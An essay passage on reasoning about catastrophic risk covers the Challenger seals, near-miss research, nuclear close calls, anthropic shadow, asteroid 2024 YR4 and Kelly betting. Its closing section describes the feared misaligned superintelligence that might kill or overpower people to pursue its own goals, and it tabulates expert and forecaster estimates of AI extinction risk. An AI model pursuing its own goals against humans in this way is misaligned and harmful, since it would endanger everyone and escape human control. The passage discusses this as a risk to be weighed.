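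The 24 safe flights could hardly have settled this disagreement. If the engineers were right, 24 safe flights had a probability of $0.99^{24}$, or about 79%. If the managers were right, they were almost certain. If you had thought the two groups equally likely to be right before the first launch, the safe flights should have lowered your credence in the engineers' figure only from 50% to about 44%. The loss of *Challenger* was much stronger evidence than all the 24 successes, and should have raised it to more than 99.8%. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and lost a second crew in 2003, which is one loss in about 68 flights.

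The early flights returned safely, but on some of them hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and sometimes it had leaked past them. Officials took these safe returns as evidence that they could accept the erosion. In one case, it had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, so they said there was "a safety factor of three." Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Nobody designed the beam to crack, so the crack means the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The erosion also varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so it could have been three times deeper on the next one.

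Feynman added that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the second. In that game, the player knows the odds. If he spins the cylinder before every shot, his chance of dying is one in six each time, however often he has survived. If he doesn't, his chance of dying rises to one in five on the second shot and one in four on the third, and after five empty chambers the sixth shot is certain to kill him.

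A player does learn something from surviving, but only to the extent that he was unsure how dangerous the game was. Suppose he finds a six-chamber revolver that has a 50% chance of holding one bullet, and he spins the cylinder before each shot. After one click, his estimate of the chance that the gun is loaded should fall from 50% to about 45%, and after ten it should be about 14%.

### Small risks repeated

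If a disaster has probability $p$ each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in $n$ years is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A 1% annual risk sounds tolerable, but over a century it gives a 63% chance of disaster.

| Annual chance | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
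| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

People who have survived 50 years of a 1% annual risk of disaster still face a 39% chance of one in the next 50. It is a mistake to think that the years without a disaster have made one less likely, or that one is "overdue". Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, calls both mistakes gambler's fallacies and thinks safety professionals are prone to the second.

The formula assumes that $p$ stays constant, but it often changes. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen came in the first half and only three in the second, because engineers had been fixing the faults they found. An average over the whole period would have exaggerated the current risk. But Feynman also found that the rules for approving flights had gradually become less strict. Engineers had once approved a part for a given running time only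 if two samples had each run successfully for twice that long. For some turbine blades, the limit became the running time at which inspectors had first found cracks. A string of successes can raise the risk if people respond by relaxing their precautions.

The formula also goes wrong if $p$ is an average over the different risks you think possible. Suppose the annual risk is either 2% or zero, and you think the two equally likely. Your credence in a disaster next year should be 1%. With $p$ at 1%, the formula gives a 63% chance of disaster within a century, but your credence should be about 43%, half the 87% chance that a 2% annual risk implies. If the century passes safely, your credence that the risk was 2% should drop to about 12%. A long clean record is therefore more reassuring when the danger may not exist, provided conditions haven't changed.

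### Near misses as reassurance

*Challenger*'s eroded seals are an example of near misses, which psychologists have studied since the 2000s. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organizations learn more easily from obvious failures than from near misses, because managers count a near miss as a success and feel safer after it. In one experiment, students planned the daily operations of a Mars rover on a computer and received payoffs that depended on the results. All of them read the same data on past failures, but only one group also read about near misses. That group took more risks, although the calculated odds were the same.

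Dillon and Tinsley then studied hurricanes with Matthew Cronin in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011). About 100 MBA students and other people interested in risk imagined that they had just bought a home on a hurricane-prone coast and had to decide whether to insure it against floods. According to ASIS's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), one group read nothing about the past, another read about a near miss the year before, and a third read about near misses in each of the last three seasons. People who knew of a near miss bought less insurance, and some bought none. In a second experiment, people who had previously escaped by chance were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* adds that the effect appeared in experts on risk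 and natural disasters as well as the general public.

A near miss doesn't always have this effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used stories about a house in a hurricane, a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen, but seeing the same sort of event as a disaster that almost happened counteracted the effect. In an experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who read about one with visible damage or about no near miss at all. The harmless story made people more optimistic in general but didn't change their willingness to take risks.

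Sandman concludes from this research that a frightening near miss usually only cancels the complacency. People who hear how close the disaster came are about as cautious as people who have heard nothing, so a manager who tells the story as a warning may gain little. He makes an exception for very vivid cases such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which terrified the public although nobody died.

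It was a mistake in these experiments to find a near miss reassuring, because the participants already had information about the risk and another lucky escape added nothing to it. In ordinary life, whether a near miss should reassure you depends on what you already know. Suppose a tank sometimes overheats. If you know that one overheating in 50 ends in an explosion, then ten a year mean an 18% chance of an explosion, and every additional one is a warning. If you have no idea how often overheating leads to an explosion, 200 harmless cases are evidence that it seldom does. Sandman thinks that safety professionals are usually in the first position and workers in the second, which would explain why a story that alarms the safety officer can reassure everybody else.

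But even after 200 harmless cases, the chance of losing the tank could still be as high as about 1.5% each time. At ten cases a year, that could mean a 14% annual chance of losing it. A worker who hadn't known the tank could overheat should also become more worried after the first case, because he has just learned of the danger.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. Dillon's *Close encounters* mentions a study of Hurricane Bertha, which threatened South Carolina in 1996 but struck North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that unnecessary evacuations for Bertha had only a minor effect on whether people left for Hurricane Fran later that year. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reviews research on farm injuries, in which some studies link near misses to greater caution and others to less. People may behave differently when their own homes are at risk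 than they do in an experiment, and a farmer who nearly loses a hand can usually see how close the accident was.

### Luck in nuclear crises

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945, so the rule of succession gives a chance of about 1.2% for the next year, with an upper bound of 3.6%. This record favors lower estimates, but only slightly. The chance of getting through all 81 years would have been 44% if the annual risk had been 1%, and 92% if it had been 0.1%. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 68% confident in the lower one. Over a century, the chance of a nuclear war is 10% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher one.

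Historians have a second kind of evidence, because they know of several occasions on which things nearly went wrong:

- In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps that lead to detonation. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.
- On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to talk him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close he came to firing.
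- On November 9, 1979, screens at American command centers showed a massive Soviet attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles.
- On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm and told his superiors so. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

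The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that scholars and officials underrate luck's role in such episodes. They infer from the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis that the leaders had it under control, but leaders can control only what they know about. President Kennedy's caution can't have stopped the B-59 from firing its torpedo, since he didn't know the torpedo was there. Some participants came to a similar view. Dean Acheson, who had advised Kennedy, credited the outcome to "plain dumb luck", and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said decades later that luck had prevented a nuclear war.

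Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, takes the opposite view in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017). He examined several dozen alleged close calls and concluded that none had brought the world close to nuclear war. On his account, human prudence and effective safeguards are enough to explain why nobody has used the weapons. The 1979 alarm supports his view, because the officers were able to check it against other sensors and did so. Petrov's case is harder to classify. He couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack. But they would have had only minutes to decide, at a time when Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike.

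"The safeguards worked" and "we were lucky" can both be true. If a safeguard stops nine accidents in ten, then each time it stops one, the safeguard worked and the people nearby were also lucky that it didn't fail. The two sides disagree about how often each episode would have ended well if it had been repeated many times. For Goldsboro, somebody could in principle estimate this by testing a thousand switches of the same kind, but there is no comparable test for the decisions of an exhausted submarine captain.

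Counting the episodes doesn't solve this problem. Suppose historians agree on 20 serious episodes in 81 years, none of which led to war. The rule of succession gives the next episode a 1 in 22 chance of leading to war. Since episodes occur about once every four years, the annual chance is about 1.1%, almost the same as before. The episodes change the estimate only if we can tell how close each came to war.

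Published estimates have to guess at this. In 2008, the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk of a full nuclear war from crises like the one over Cuba. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year, and one of the three had done so. He then put the chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 10% and 50%, and gave the same range for the chance that one use would lead to full-scale war. At the low end, the annual risk is

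$$0.06 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0002,$$

or 0.02%, and at the high end it is 0.5%. Over a century, those figures come to about 2% and 39%. The last two numbers in the calculation matter most, and they come from judgment, because no crisis between nuclear powers has ever gone that far.

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) studied a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches missiles in response. Using records of American false alarms, they estimated a 90% range for the annual risk of about 0.02% to 7%, assuming a launch could happen in calm periods as well as in crises. The top of that range is hard to reconcile with the record, since a steady risk of 7% a year would have given the world less than a 1% chance of avoiding such a war for 81 years. The record is consistent with the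 bottom of the range, but also with any lower risk.

Both estimates also depend on a past that may not resemble the present. The superpowers set up a hotline after the Cuban crisis and later dismantled most of their warheads, while more countries acquired nuclear weapons. Some close calls stayed secret for decades, and others may still be secret. The claim that 81 peaceful years make the annual risk negligible would be just as hard to defend as any exact figure for that risk.

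### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

A nuclear war in 1983 would probably have left survivors, who would know that the world's good luck had ended. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who looks back over history will find no human extinction, however likely it was.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer, illustrates the difficulty with a simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let $P$ be the chance of a huge natural disaster, such as a supervolcano, during some past period, and let $Q$ be the chance that humans survive it. Given that we exist, the probability that the disaster happened is

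$$\frac{PQ}{(1-P) + PQ}.$$

If $P$ and $Q$ are both 10%, this is about 1.1%. People who took the frequency of such disasters in the pasts of surviving worlds as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of about nine. The deadlier the disaster, the larger the error, and if nobody could survive it, they would put the risk at zero. According to one speculative hypothesis, the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago came close to killing everyone, leaving only about a thousand humans alive.

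Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) apply the argument to asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars in *Anthropic Shadow*. Scientists estimate these risks from how often such events happened in the past. Ćirković and colleagues argue that this method systematically underestimates the risk from the kinds of events that would have prevented us from existing. The "shadow" is the part of possible history that nobody could have observed.

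Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that nobody could discover such a catastrophe in their own past but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record. The revolver helps explain how both could be true. A player who has heard ten clicks from a gun that may be loaded could not have observed a fatal shot, but he should still think the gun is probably empty, because an empty gun was more likely to leave him alive. A friend watching would reach the same conclusion, and it would be strange for the two to disagree after hearing the same ten clicks.

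Ćirković's model allows both ways of reasoning. Suppose the chance of disaster in each of ten periods was either 10% or 0.1%, with $Q$ still at 10%. The probability that all ten would pass without a disaster is 35% at the higher figure and 99% at the lower, so a clean record favors the lower figure by nearly three to one. But if we take human survival as given instead of counting it as evidence, the probabilities become 90% and 99.9%, and the record hardly favors either figure. The shadow appears only if we reason in this second way.

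Survival is sometimes background information rather than evidence. For example, a journalist who interviews only people who have survived ten pulls of a revolver's trigger will hear about ten clicks whether or not the guns were loaded, so the clicks are no evidence about the guns. A defender of the anthropic shadow could say that we are in her position, because in a big enough universe somebody was bound to survive. A critic could reply that we didn't choose ourselves from a list of survivors, and that we might easily not have been here. Philosophers haven't agreed on how to reason about one's own existence, so this part of the dispute is still open. But even if the critics are right, a clean record is only ordinary evidence, which is weak if the record is short.

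Evidence from elsewhere can sometimes avoid the problem. The Moon, for example, keeps its craters whatever happens to life on Earth. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom use the ages of planets. If cosmic disasters often sterilized habitable planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early enough to produce them before a disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare. They calculate that a habitable planet suffers one at most about once in a billion years. Their bound covers only disasters unrelated to human activity, so it is no reason to worry less about nuclear weapons.

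## Reducing the chance of disaster or accepting it

People can make most large disasters less probable, whereas nobody can influence a fair lottery draw once ticket sales have closed. The owner of a cracked bridge can mend the girder, and a city that cannot prevent an earthquake can still make its schools much less likely to collapse in one. In informal arguments about catastrophe, people sometimes call this "rigging the lottery", as opposed to leaving the result to chance. The phrase usually refers only to reducing the probability of disaster, not to cheating.

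### What a lower chance is worth

Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and lowers the probability of a loss $L$ from $p_0$ to $p_1$. Its net value is

$$(p_0 - p_1)L - C.$$

In the barge case, Judge Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss. If a precaution removes the risk entirely, this is the same as comparing its cost with the expected loss it prevents, but most precautions only reduce the risk.

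Take a bridge with 200 people on it. Repairs that lower its chance of collapse from 2% to 1% save $0.01 \times 200 = 2$ lives on average. Repairs that lower the chance from 50% to 49% also save two. Going from 2% to 1% sounds much better, because it halves the risk, while a bridge with a 49% chance of falling still sounds hopeless, but the expected saving is the same. (Someone who is risk-averse in Buchak's sense could reasonably value the cut from 2% to 1% about twice as much.)

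Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% may be harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%, because engineers have to eliminate half of the remaining danger rather than a fiftieth, probably after others have made the easy repairs. A bridge with a 50% risk may well have a fault they could fix in an afternoon. But the cut from 2% could be easier if that risk comes from one loose bolt and the 50% risk comes from a riverbed that is washing away.

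Other dangers also affect the value of a repair. Suppose there is a separate 50% chance that a flood will sweep the bridge away with everybody on it. Mending the girder then lowers the total chance of collapse only from 51% to 50.5%, because half the time the flood would have killed the same people anyway. The repair saves one life on average instead of two. That is a reason to spend less on it, but a high chance of disaster from other causes doesn't make it worthless.

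### An asteroid whose odds changed by themselves

An inspector who finds no crack in a girder lowers your estimate of the chance that the bridge will fall, but she hasn't made the bridge stronger. People easily confuse learning the odds with changing them, because the stated probability falls in both cases. The stated probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 rose and fell for more than a year, though nobody had done anything to change the asteroid's path.

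A survey telescope in Chile spotted it on December 27, 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth, as Borzych recounts in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), a review for NASA. It is about 60 meters across. The object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was only about 20 meters across, and it injured more than 1,500 people and damaged over 7,200 buildings. Early calculations gave 2024 YR4 a small chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032. The later estimates come from Borzych and from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025):

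| Date | Estimated chance of hitting Earth |
|---|---|
| Soon after discovery | about 0.05% |
| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% |
| January 29 | 1.3% |
| February 18 | 3.1% |
| February 19 | 1.5% |
| February 20 | 0.28% |
| Late February | 0.004% |

The 3.1% was the highest chance NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. On the day its own estimate peaked at 2.8%, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) said that a rise was to be expected. Astronomers knew only the region in which the asteroid would be in 2032. As they narrowed it down, Earth filled a larger share of it.

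Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide. Suppose the asteroid will cross somewhere on a line 1.27 million kilometers long that runs through Earth, and every point is equally likely. The chance of a hit is then about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometers and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If later observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

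So an estimate can climb before it collapses without anyone having made a mistake or panicked. But at most half of the asteroids with a 1% chance of hitting should ever reach 2%. Of a hundred such asteroids, about one will hit. If more than 50 of them reached 2%, more than one should hit, which contradicts the original figure. If estimates rise more often than this, they were too low to begin with.

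Stefánsson uses an asteroid as his example of a catastrophic risk whose probability people can treat as objective for practical purposes. The probability for 2024 YR4 came from ignorance about a path that was already practically settled. On February 18, the three centers that calculated it gave 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. People could still treat the probability as objective for practical purposes, because nobody had a better figure than about 3% and the differences between the centers' estimates were too small to affect what anyone should do.

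### What the officials did at one per cent

When 2024 YR4's estimated chance of hitting Earth passed 1%, the asteroid went from level 1 to level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines an object's chance of impact with the damage it could do. Level 3 requires at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) also has to issue a warning when an object more than 10 meters across has an impact chance above 1%. On January 29 it sent the United Nations its first such warning outside an exercise.

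The related Space Mission Planning Advisory Group advises space agencies on missions to deflect asteroids. Its guidelines suggest that it start planning when an object more than 50 meters across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. The asteroid met all three conditions. But on February 5 the group decided that it was too early to recommend a mission and that it would reconsider around the end of April, when the asteroid would be fading from view.

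Borzych mentions that ESA advised its partners to point out, when answering journalists, that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. This is true, and it may calm somebody who has read an alarming headline. It would have been a poor reason for doing nothing, and the agencies instead spent the next few weeks finding out more.

Waiting for information can be much cheaper than acting at once. Suppose an impact would cause $100 billion of damage, and a $1 billion mission would certainly prevent it. If the chance of impact is 3%, the expected loss is $3 billion, so launching the mission is better than doing nothing. If three more months of observation will settle whether the impact will happen and still leave time to launch, waiting is better still. There is a 97% chance that the mission will be unnecessary, so waiting reduces its expected cost from $1 billion to $30 million. If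 waiting would mean missing the only launch window, the government should launch now.

The planning group had an easier decision because NASA judged that waiting until the asteroid faded from view would lose little time. The decision would have been harder if the estimated chance of impact had still been 3% by then, since telescopes on the ground couldn't have seen the asteroid again until 2028, only four years before the possible impact. The group might then have had to plan a mission that would probably prove unnecessary.

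Astronomers settled the question within a few weeks. Observations by the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the estimated chance of impact on February 19, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, and the asteroid soon dropped to level 0. IAWN's *2024 YR4* records a final notice on February 24. The expected miss doesn't show that the 3.1% estimate was too high, just as the discovery of the neutrons didn't show that Fermi's 10% estimate was too low.

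As the chance of hitting Earth fell, the chance of hitting the Moon rose, reaching 4.3%. The James Webb Space Telescope then observed the asteroid on February 18 and 26, 2026, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculate that it will pass about 22,900 kilometers from the Moon's center, give or take 800 kilometers. Observers on the ground could not have ruled out an impact until two years later. NASA (2026) explained that the chance had fallen to zero because astronomers knew the path more precisely, not because the path had shifted. In September 2026, Farnocchia confirmed in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that the asteroid can't hit Earth or the Moon for at least a hundred years.

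Engineers could also have tried to change the odds. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found many possible launch windows. A spacecraft could have struck the asteroid at about 13.5 kilometers per second, much as NASA's DART spacecraft struck the small asteroid Dimorphos in 2022 and altered its orbit. Such a mission would have made an impact less likely even if astronomers had learned nothing new. The observations could not have changed the asteroid's path, and if it had been on course for Earth, they would have raised the estimated probability of impact toward 100%.

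### When to accept a chance

Sometimes nothing can reduce a risk. If a star near enough to harm us were about to explode, nobody could stop it, and accepting that wouldn't be complacent. But before accepting a risk, people should be sure that they can reduce neither its probability nor its severity. A city in the path of a 60-meter asteroid could still evacuate if it was too late to deflect it. The impact would be just as likely but far less severe.

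Accepting a risk is also reasonable when reducing it would cost more than it saves. In February 2025, ESA asked whether NASA's Lucy spacecraft, which was on its way to asteroids that share Jupiter's orbit, could take pictures of 2024 YR4. The Lucy team thought it might be possible, but even studying the idea further would have been costly and risky. The pictures might have made the estimate of 2024 YR4's orbit ten times more precise, but telescopes on the ground could do the same within a month. Nobody made a formal request, which seems reasonable given how little the pictures would have added.

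A precaution may also create a larger risk than the one it removes. When asteroid 2024 YR4 still threatened the Moon, some researchers considered deflecting it. *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* reports estimates that debris from a lunar impact could raise the number of tiny meteoroids in low Earth orbit to as much as 1,000 times the normal level for a few days, which could damage satellites. But ScienceAlert pointed out that if engineers had the asteroid's mass wrong, they might accidentally send it toward Earth. Suppose an Earth impact would be a hundred times as bad as a lunar one. A mission that removed the whole 4.3% risk of a lunar impact would then do more harm than good if it had more than a 0.043% chance of causing an Earth impact.

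Finally, doing nothing may itself be dangerous. One patient in fifty dies during a certain heart operation, but without it, a particular patient has a 30% chance of dying within the year. If the operation would cure him, it lowers his chance of death from 30% to 2%, so he isn't leaving his life to luck by agreeing to it. A man who takes a 2% chance of death on a dare runs the same risk, but he could have avoided it by staying at home. Both men will probably survive, but only the patient has a good reason to go ahead, because the operation makes him less likely to die.

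The patient should also keep looking for ways to lower the 2% risk. If another hospital loses only one patient in a hundred, and he can get there in time, he should have the operation there. Agreeing to the operation doesn't commit him to a 2% risk. The comparison with a 30% chance of death shows that the operation is better than no operation, but not that his own hospital is the best place to have it.

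### Repeated bets and ruin

A gamble that is worth taking once can be disastrous if someone keeps taking it. Suppose a gambler with $100 can bet on heads at even money with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If he stakes everything on each of ten tosses, he will end up with about $619 on average, more than under any other plan. But he will lose everything unless all ten tosses land heads, so he has a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. The whole average comes from the 0.6% chance that he ends with $102,400.

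John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published a more cautious rule in 1956. Let $p$ be the chance of winning, $q = 1 - p$ the chance of losing, and $b$ the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins. The gambler should stake this fraction of his money:

$$f = p - \frac{q}{b}.$$

For the biased coin, $f = 0.6 - 0.4/1 = 0.2$, so he should stake a fifth of what he has on each toss. The formula comes from the rate at which his money grows. A win multiplies it by $1 + bf$ and a loss multiplies it by $1 - f$, so the average growth per bet, on a logarithmic scale, is

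$$p \ln(1 + bf) + q \ln(1 - f).$$

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives Kelly's formula. If there is any chance of losing, the fraction is below 1, so a gambler who follows the rule never stakes everything.

Suppose he bets a hundred times and the coin lands heads 60 times, as it typically would. If he stakes a fifth of his money each time, his $100 becomes about $750. If he stakes half, it shrinks to about $3, although every bet was in his favor. If he stakes everything, he is broke after the first tails.

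On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applied Kelly's idea to civilization, with advanced AI as the main case. He thinks technology in general is a great bet, and that people have often lost a lot by being too cautious about it. But he argues that nobody should stake everything even on a great bet, and that "pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%."

Several of his readers objected that Kelly's rule tells you how to maximize your expected utility if your utility is the logarithm of your wealth, so it doesn't compete with maximizing expected utility. If every extra dollar is worth the same to you, you should stake everything. Another reader replied that one attraction of the rule doesn't depend on your utility. Over enough rounds, a gambler who uses it will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes some other fraction.

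Both points are correct, but they aren't enough to decide what a civilization should do. Humanity's survival can't be staked in part, the way a gambler can stake a fifth of his money. If we take the formula literally and treat extinction as having nothing left, the utility of extinction is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. The rule would then forbid any chance of extinction, however small, for any benefit, however large. It would even forbid driving to the grocery shop near the diplomatic buildings. Kelly's rule is a good reason to doubt that the highest average is always best, but we can't use it to work out how large a chance of extinction is too large.

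One reader made the reverse argument, that a country can pursue a technology a little at a time, but if it refuses to pursue it at all, it is betting 100% that the technology is bad. This has some force, because the technology might have prevented another disaster. However, refusal is reversible, unlike extinction, because a government can change its mind the next year.

Another reader suggested treating research as many small bets, raising the stakes if the early ones go well. That is sensible when each bet can lose only a small amount, as with a new kind of reactor that would at worst contaminate one site. It doesn't help when any one bet could kill everyone. If each of a hundred projects has an independent 1% chance of doing so, one of them probably will, no matter how small the projects are.

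A further objection is that a country can't escape the risk of a dangerous technology the way a gambler can walk away from a casino, because it can't make its rivals give up the technology too. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% when every country develops the technology and 4% when one stays out, that country's decision lowers the risk by only one percentage point. Staying out may still be worthwhile, and an agreement that kept every country out would lower the risk by all five points.

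Alexander's argument is most useful as a warning about repetition. If a society repeatedly takes a gamble that has a chance $p$ of destroying it each time, it will last $1/p$ rounds on average. Lowering the chance from 2% to 1% raises that average from 50 rounds to 100, but lowering it from 50% to 49% raises it only from 2 rounds to about 2.04. The two cuts are equally valuable to people who cross a bridge once, but the cut from 2% to 1% is worth far more to people who have to cross it every day.

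A constant risk, however small, will eventually destroy a society that keeps taking it. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every round, the total risk can't exceed 2%, however many rounds there are. A society can therefore keep taking risks with its survival only if it keeps reducing them.

### Who bears the risk

Interfering with a lottery can be unfair, and people who object to it are thinking of cases where someone escapes a danger by shifting it to others. Suppose a ship is sinking, and one of its ten sailors must go below to close a valve, which will kill him. They draw straws, so each has a 10% chance of dying. If one of them secretly marks the short straw, his own chance drops to zero and everyone else's rises to about 11%, because exactly one sailor will still die. But if he finds a way to close the valve from the deck, nobody has to die and no one else's risk goes up.

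The philosopher John Broome argues that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. All ten sailors have an equal claim to be spared, but only nine can be. The draw is fair because it gives each claim an equal chance of being satisfied, which is the next best thing to satisfying them all. Broome doesn't think fairness always outweighs everything else. If only one of the sailors can navigate, and the rest would die without him, it may be right to leave him out of the draw even though that is unfair to the others.

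Stefánsson raises the problem that equal treatment can also conflict with avoiding catastrophe. Some people would think it fairer for all ten sailors to go below together, with a 10% chance that they all drown, than to sacrifice one man. But the ship might then lose its whole crew, just as the remote village might lose both its doctors.

The sailors had a say, but most people who live below a dam or near a chemical plant never agreed to the risk. It isn't obvious that imposing it on them is justified just because the total benefits exceed the expected harm. A factory's profits could outweigh the expected harm to its neighbors even if the neighbors get none of the money. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that adding up costs and benefits overlooks this, and that everyone has a moral right not to have others put them at risk. If that right were absolute, nobody could drive a car, since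 every driver slightly endangers people who haven't consented. So he allows others to override it when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed, as when people accept the risk from other drivers in exchange for being able to drive themselves.

Johann Frick, another philosopher, asks whether we could justify a policy to each person separately, given their prospects at the time of the decision. Suppose a town of 100,000 people lets its ambulances speed. Each year this saves 20 patients and kills one pedestrian. If all residents have the same chance of being saved and the same chance of being run over, each resident's annual chance of dying falls by 19 in 100,000. The town can justify the policy to every resident in advance, including the one who will be run over. A philosopher who considered only how people actually fare would have to weigh the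 pedestrian's death against each patient's death, and would find it much harder to explain why the pedestrian should have accepted the policy.

Critics worry that Frick's test allows too much. A hospital could draw one resident's name each year and use him in a fatal experiment that saves 20 others, and this would improve everyone's prospects as much as the ambulances do. Frick replies that a policy has to be justifiable at each stage. Once the hospital has drawn a name, it must justify the experiment to the person it is about to kill, and it can't. The ambulance policy avoids this problem because a driver never has to decide to kill a particular pedestrian.

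Reducing a risk can also move some of it to somebody else. Suppose an asteroid is certain to hit country A. A mission to deflect it has a 90% chance of making it miss Earth and a 10% chance of pushing it too weakly, so that it hits country B instead. The mission reduces the chance that anyone is hit from 100% to 10%, but the people of B, who were safe before, now face a 10% chance of disaster that they never agreed to. On Frick's approach, the mission still seems justified, because someone in A has a much stronger complaint if it doesn't go ahead than someone in B has if it does. Hansson would ask what B gets in return. If the two countries had agreed in advance to protect whichever of them an asteroid threatened, B's risk would be part of an arrangement that also protects B. Without such an agreement, A should at least help to pay for B's evacuation plans before launching the mission.

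## The dispute over relying on luck with advanced AI

Astronomers agreed on how to estimate the risk from asteroid 2024 YR4, and a few weeks of observation settled the question. Nobody has a comparable method for advanced AI. People disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and even those who agree on the probability disagree about what to do.

Most of the fear concerns superintelligence, AI that would reason and plan far better than any human. Nobody has built one, but if somebody does, it might be "misaligned", meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers intended, and it might kill or permanently overpower people to achieve its own goals. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and its competitor OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could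 Kill Humans*. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing that humanity "will be quite lucky" to find a narrow path between the bad outcomes.

### What the experts estimated

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading journals and conferences. They asked some of them how likely it was, with no deadline, that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording.

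Researchers answered the latest AI Impacts survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 of those who replied were eligible. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names.

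Other forecasters have considered outcomes of different severity. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance of literal extinction. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* considered much smaller disasters.

| People asked | Date | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
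| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.4% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | An AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% |
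| Superforecasters | May–June 2026 | An AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 70% |

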